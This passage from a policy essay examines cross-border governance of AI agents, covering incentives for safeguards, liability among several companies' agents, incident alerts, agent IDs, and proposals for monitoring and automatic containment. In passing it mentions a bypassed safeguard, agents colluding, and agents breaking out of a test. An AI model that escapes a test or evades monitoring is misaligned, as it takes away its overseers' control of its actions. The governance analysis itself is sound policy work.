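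A developer's home government has much more power. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after a report that someone had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Foreign companies that relied on the models also lost access, and their governments had no say. A home government's control can therefore protect or disrupt other countries. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for intermediate options.

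Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, even the home government loses control of the model. Anyone can then run copies, and nobody can recall them all. The second premise therefore holds for these models, but in a way that may not help its supporters, because an agreement among governments could not control the source either.

### A safeguard that one country will not pay for

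The third premise is about incentives. Suppose a safeguard costs country A 60 and prevents losses of 40 in A and 80 in country B. Adopting it would leave A worse off by 60 − 40 = 20, so A declines if it considers only its own losses. Yet the two countries together would gain 40 + 80 − 60 = 60.

B could pay A to adopt the safeguard. Any payment between 20 and 80 leaves both better off, and a payment of 50 gives each a gain of 30. A deal is harder to reach if the 80 is spread over eight countries that would each save 10. No single country would pay the 20 that A needs, and each would prefer to let the others pay. A might also exaggerate its costs, or neglect a cheap safeguard in the hope that someone will pay for it.

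A shared rule works best when each country's agents put the other at risk. Suppose B faces the same choice about its own agents, with the two countries' costs and benefits swapped. The table shows each country's gain or loss compared with having no safeguards.

| | B adopts | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | A gains 60, B gains 60 | A loses 20, B gains 80 |
| A declines | A gains 80, B loses 20 | No change |

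Whatever B does, A is 20 better off if it declines, and the same is true for B. Left to themselves, both decline and give up a gain of 60 each. A binding rule would fix this. Even without a court to enforce it, the rule could last if each country would permanently drop its safeguard once the other did. Let *d* be the value a country places on the next round's gains relative to this round's. A keeps to the rule if

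60/(1 − *d*) ≥ 80,

which requires a *d* of at least 0.25. This is the same reasoning by which two sellers can keep prices high without an agreement, and it likewise fails if cheating goes unnoticed.

If all the risky agents come from A, however, a shared rule alone leaves A 20 worse off, so A would need something in return, such as access to B's market. This case is closer to the present situation, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

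Liability changes A's choice in another way. If A has to compensate B, doing nothing costs it 40 + 80 = 120, compared with 60 for the safeguard. Full compensation isn't even necessary. If B recovers a share *s* of its losses, A adopts the safeguard whenever

40 + 80*s* > 60,

that is, whenever B can expect to recover more than a quarter. But if victims can rarely prove whose agents harmed them, the expected share may be lower than that.

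Nobody has measured the real costs and losses. Whether a country adopts a safeguard without an agreement depends heavily on its own share of the harm, as Germany's decision to retrofit its inverters suggests. If A's own saving were 70 instead of 40, it would adopt the safeguard without any agreement.

A company usually makes the first decision, and it may bear even less of the harm than its country does. In an IMF note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) see limited private incentives to manage cyber risk adequately. A national regulator can correct the part of this problem that falls within its own country.

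### What joint action has achieved so far

In the example, joint action is worthwhile only if negotiating, checking and enforcing it costs less than 60. Europe's common rules for connecting generators to the grid are the most encouraging precedent in the table, but the EU already had the power to make laws for most of the countries involved.

Attempts at global regulation have mostly produced proposals. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for mandatory testing before release and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. Twenty-two leaders signed it, but not those of the United States or China, according to Biometric Update. Five days later, Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards. A convention would still have to settle whether countries must accept each other's test results and whether an international body could enforce the rules.

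In a text the French presidency announced in November, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the announcement included no timetable or penalties.

Technical cooperation has gone further. In July, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications standards, started a group on the identity of people and agents with the backing of 54 governments. But a standard for how agents identify themselves doesn't oblige anyone to adopt it. The fourth premise is therefore fairly plausible for formats and alerts, but much less plausible for binding rules with inspections.

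### Resilience and market power

A sceptic could accept the first three premises and still say that each country should simply protect itself. David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the one way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations. Good evidence for this view comes from two responses that did not require a treaty on the original cause. Automatic disconnection at the French border helped keep the Iberian blackout from spreading. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, its British arm was a separate company, and the Bank of England arranged the arm's sale to HSBC for £1 by the following Monday.

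Resilience can also be nearly as efficient as control at the source. If B can prevent its loss of 80 by spending 30 on its own defences, it gains 50 without A's help, close to the joint gain of 60. But if eight countries each have to spend 8 to save 10, they gain only 16 in total, whereas a single safeguard at the source protects all of them.

Some countries cannot afford good defences, and even rich countries need to know what to defend against. The Medicare portal stayed open to the same attack for weeks because the relevant facts were in California. The IMF puts resilience first but also calls for more international information-sharing and help for developing countries. Resilience reduces the number of problems that need joint action, but governments still need a way to learn what foreign companies have found.

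A second objection is that a country or bloc with a large market can regulate foreign companies by itself. The EU AI Act already applies to foreign developers that sell models in Europe. In the example, if A's companies would lose more than 20 by leaving B's market, B can get the safeguard by making it a condition of sale.

Access rules work well for safeguards that developers build into a model during training, because a separate version for each country would be expensive. They work less well for settings that a company can change by location, as xAI did with Grok. Smaller countries also have less bargaining power. And access rules have little effect on agents that a company runs only for its own research, as in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases.

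### Uniformity, secrecy and American opposition

Common rules could increase systemic risk. If every developer trains its agents to pass the same test, the agents may all share whatever weakness the test misses. If governments approve only a few suppliers, more firms will depend on the same ones. Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, warns against favouring a small set of approved AI providers or encouraging firms to converge.

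A common rule can instead require variety, as Germany's retrofit rule did for older inverters. It can also standardise the format of incident reports without affecting how agents make decisions. Tests are harder to fix because developers will build their agents to pass them. Evaluators could keep some tests secret and change them often, but that would only reduce the problem.

The next objection is that rivals will not share sensitive information. This reluctance could also hinder the channel between Washington and Beijing. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 academic and industry experts, lists leaks and attacks on the reporting process among the risks of reporting incidents with agents. For instance, an attacker might file false reports to get a competitor's agents shut down.

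Rival governments have agreed to share limited facts before. In 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments including the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. A country whose accident could send dangerous radiation abroad must tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where, but it need not hand over its reactor designs. A short alert about an AI incident could also leave out how the model works.

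The comparison with Chernobyl is imperfect because an incident involving an AI agent may be easier to hide. Swedish instruments picked up the radiation before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, so it had little chance of staying secret. An agent that enters a little-used server may leave no sign that its victim notices, which makes staying silent more tempting. Governments may need their own ways to detect agents, or penalties for companies that hide an incident.

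American opposition is the most serious obstacle to international regulation. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, said the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*. He argued that a focus on safety protects established companies, shuts developing countries out of the AI economy and gives governments an excuse for tyrannical control. He repeated the rejection at the Security Council in September and urged countries to regulate through their own legislatures, as Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports. His position is more than a defence of American companies, because voters can remove their own legislators but have little influence over an international agency.

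Still, Kratsios was objecting to central control, and governments can cooperate without it. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in coordinating on cybersecurity, infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). He said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed, but it has since agreed to set up an incident channel with China. American opposition probably rules out a world regulator for now but still allows governments to exchange warnings.

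### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

International law already limits what a country may let happen on its territory. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. In an arbitration that ended in 1941, Canada had to compensate the United States because fumes from a private smelter had damaged land across the border.

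Verfassungsblog (2024) discusses a state's duty not to let its territory be used against other states' rights, as an alternative to treating a machine's actions as the state's own. The duty requires reasonable care, or due diligence, but does not require a state to prevent all harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the duty covers threats to life from AI, even if no person intends them. It cites a European ruling that a natural disaster can trigger a state's duty to protect life, and an Inter-American ruling on cross-border environmental damage. These precedents give less support to a claim over stolen files or a fall in share prices. Just Security says only that international law "arguably" imposes such a duty for AI agents.

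Causation is another difficulty. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates whether the harm would have happened anyway from whether the link between conduct and harm was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. A government could deny causing a disruption that many countries' agents produced together, just as a company could under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Foreseeability has become easier to show, because a government could hardly claim now, as it might have before 2026, that nobody expected agents to break out of a test.

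Even a clear breach of international law may have no consequence. Just Security notes that no central body enforces this law and that divisions often paralyse the Security Council. It adds that companies are not directly bound, so a government has to turn its own duty into rules for them. Luo (2026) proposes doing this partly through cloud and computing providers, which can identify customers, preserve records and restrict access. Providers' duties would grow with the severity and likelihood of the harm, and with how much they know and control. This could help against an anonymous customer who rents servers for a swarm of fake accounts. It would have helped less in the Hugging Face case, where the customer would have been a well-known company running what it thought was an ordinary test.

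### Who pays when several companies' agents cause harm

A victim is more likely to sue a company than a government. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out on a law journal's blog that the law does not settle which company should pay when several companies' agents cause the harm together.

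Suppose company X's agent receives a task and passes part of it to Y's agent, which calls Z's. Existing doctrines fit this badly:

- The rules on faulty components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts, but here X's agent chose the others while it was working.
- An employer's liability for its workers depends on someone having authorised the action, and no person chose this combination of agents.
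- A court could hold all three companies jointly responsible, but it would need records of what passed between the agents to divide the blame. Often nobody keeps them.

Srinivasan therefore proposes mandatory records of every handoff, a verifiable identity for each agent, and explicit rules for dividing liability. The choice of liability rule matters most when one company can't be made to pay. Suppose a court divides the blame for a loss of 90 among three companies, with 50 per cent for X, 30 for Y and 20 for Z. If each company pays only its own share and Z is in a country that won't enforce the judgment, the victim loses 18. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full 90 from X, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. A third option is to presume that the company whose agent handed out the work is mainly responsible, unless it proves otherwise.

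Joint liability helps the victim but could be harsh on X, which might respond by refusing to let its agents deal with foreign ones. Records of handoffs also wouldn't help if the agents never deal with one another. For example, a hundred agents with different owners could react to the same news by withdrawing deposits, and each owner may have acted lawfully.

When harm crosses a border, a legal claim also raises the questions of which court hears the case and whose law applies. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. His claim involved only one victim and one company but still raised both questions, and it never went ahead.

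Tran looks for models in other fields, including nuclear law, which makes the operator of a power station liable, whoever supplied the faulty part. Victims know whom to sue, and the operator can insure itself up to a limit. Choosing an equivalent for AI agents is harder because the developer, the cloud provider and the customer each control something different. A pooled compensation fund would avoid that choice, but taxpayers could end up covering a private company's risks. Tran does not recommend a particular institution, partly because rivalry between states makes a binding agreement unlikely.

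### Three sets of proposals

Partnership on AI, the IMF and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which worked with the Brookings Institution, all want more cooperation, but they are concerned with different problems.

Partnership on AI starts from existing international law and human rights. It asks governments and companies for testing before and after release, detection of failures, limits on what agents can do, and remedies for people harmed. It also wants the UN to appoint an expert to clarify how human rights law applies to agents. Elsewhere, it calls for an open collection of shared evaluations and for cooperation on agents deployed across borders. Its legal case is the most developed of the three, but most of the safeguards would make individual agents safer without testing how they behave together.

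The IMF is concerned with the financial system. Adrian wants authorities to map which firms depend on which AI suppliers, set minimum standards for the most important suppliers and prepare for outages that hit many firms at once. Adrian also wants stress tests to account for how fast AI systems act and how they affect one another. These proposals directly address correlated behaviour, which the Partnership on AI list mostly leaves out. They would also fit into central banks' existing work. The IMF can examine a country's financial system and give advice, but it does not regulate banks or AI developers.

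The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, is the only one of the three to start from interaction. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* presents five areas for action that came out of a workshop with Brookings:

- identify agents through standard IDs and registries of models;
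- evaluate how they behave with other agents, including whether they collude;
- monitor them continuously, with containment that works automatically;
- report incidents before they grow into wider failures;
- use liability, insurance and government purchasing to reward careful companies.

This list covers the most ground, but someone still has to carry it out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* announces a follow-up seminar on which actors are best placed to do so. The proposals are also in tension, because automatic containment built on a common design could make many agents stop at the same moment. Adrian's warning about convergence should therefore apply to safety tools too.

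### What a country can do alone

One way to sort the proposals is to ask whether a measure still works if other countries do nothing.

| What it requires | Measures | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| One country acting alone | Trading halts, limits enforced by banks and car chargers, second suppliers, conditions for selling a model, a monitored address for incident reports | Australia could have read OpenAI's email sooner |
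| Shared information | Incident alerts, maps of common dependencies, comparison of records, joint exercises | OpenAI and Hugging Face understood the attack only after comparing records |
| Common rules | Settings for devices on a shared grid, agent IDs accepted abroad, recognition of test results, rules on which court hears a claim | Inverters outside Germany still switched off too early |

A government can take every measure in the first row now, and doing so would reduce much of the potential harm. These measures are not enough when the government needs information held in another country, or when foreign devices on the same grid can undo the benefit. Sharing information looks like the best next step, because alerts require few resources and the United States has not ruled them out.

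A bank could refuse access to any AI agent without an ID, whatever other countries decide, but a foreign customer's agent would need an ID that the bank could check. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) compares agent IDs with the tracking systems that broadcast a ship's position and identity. A crew can turn its system off to hide the ship, and a malicious agent would not carry an accurate ID, so agent IDs depend on services turning away agents that don't identify themselves. AI Frontiers suggests stricter requirements for more consequential actions, much as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

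Reid and colleagues also want the ID to distinguish individual agents, not just models. An ID that named only the model would not have distinguished most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack from one another.

Some technical measures also need rules shared across countries. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes rollbacks, which would undo an agent's actions after something goes wrong. Within one country, a law could let a bank reverse a mistaken transfer. But if the money has reached a foreign bank and the recipient has spent it, reversing the transfer means deciding under two legal systems who takes the loss.

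National laws can also make later cooperation easier. Australia plans to require companies to report incidents. Its law could adopt the OECD's common reporting format and let the new regulator share urgent reports with other governments. If the law kept every report confidential within Australia, a neighbour with the same weakness might learn of it only after an incident of its own.
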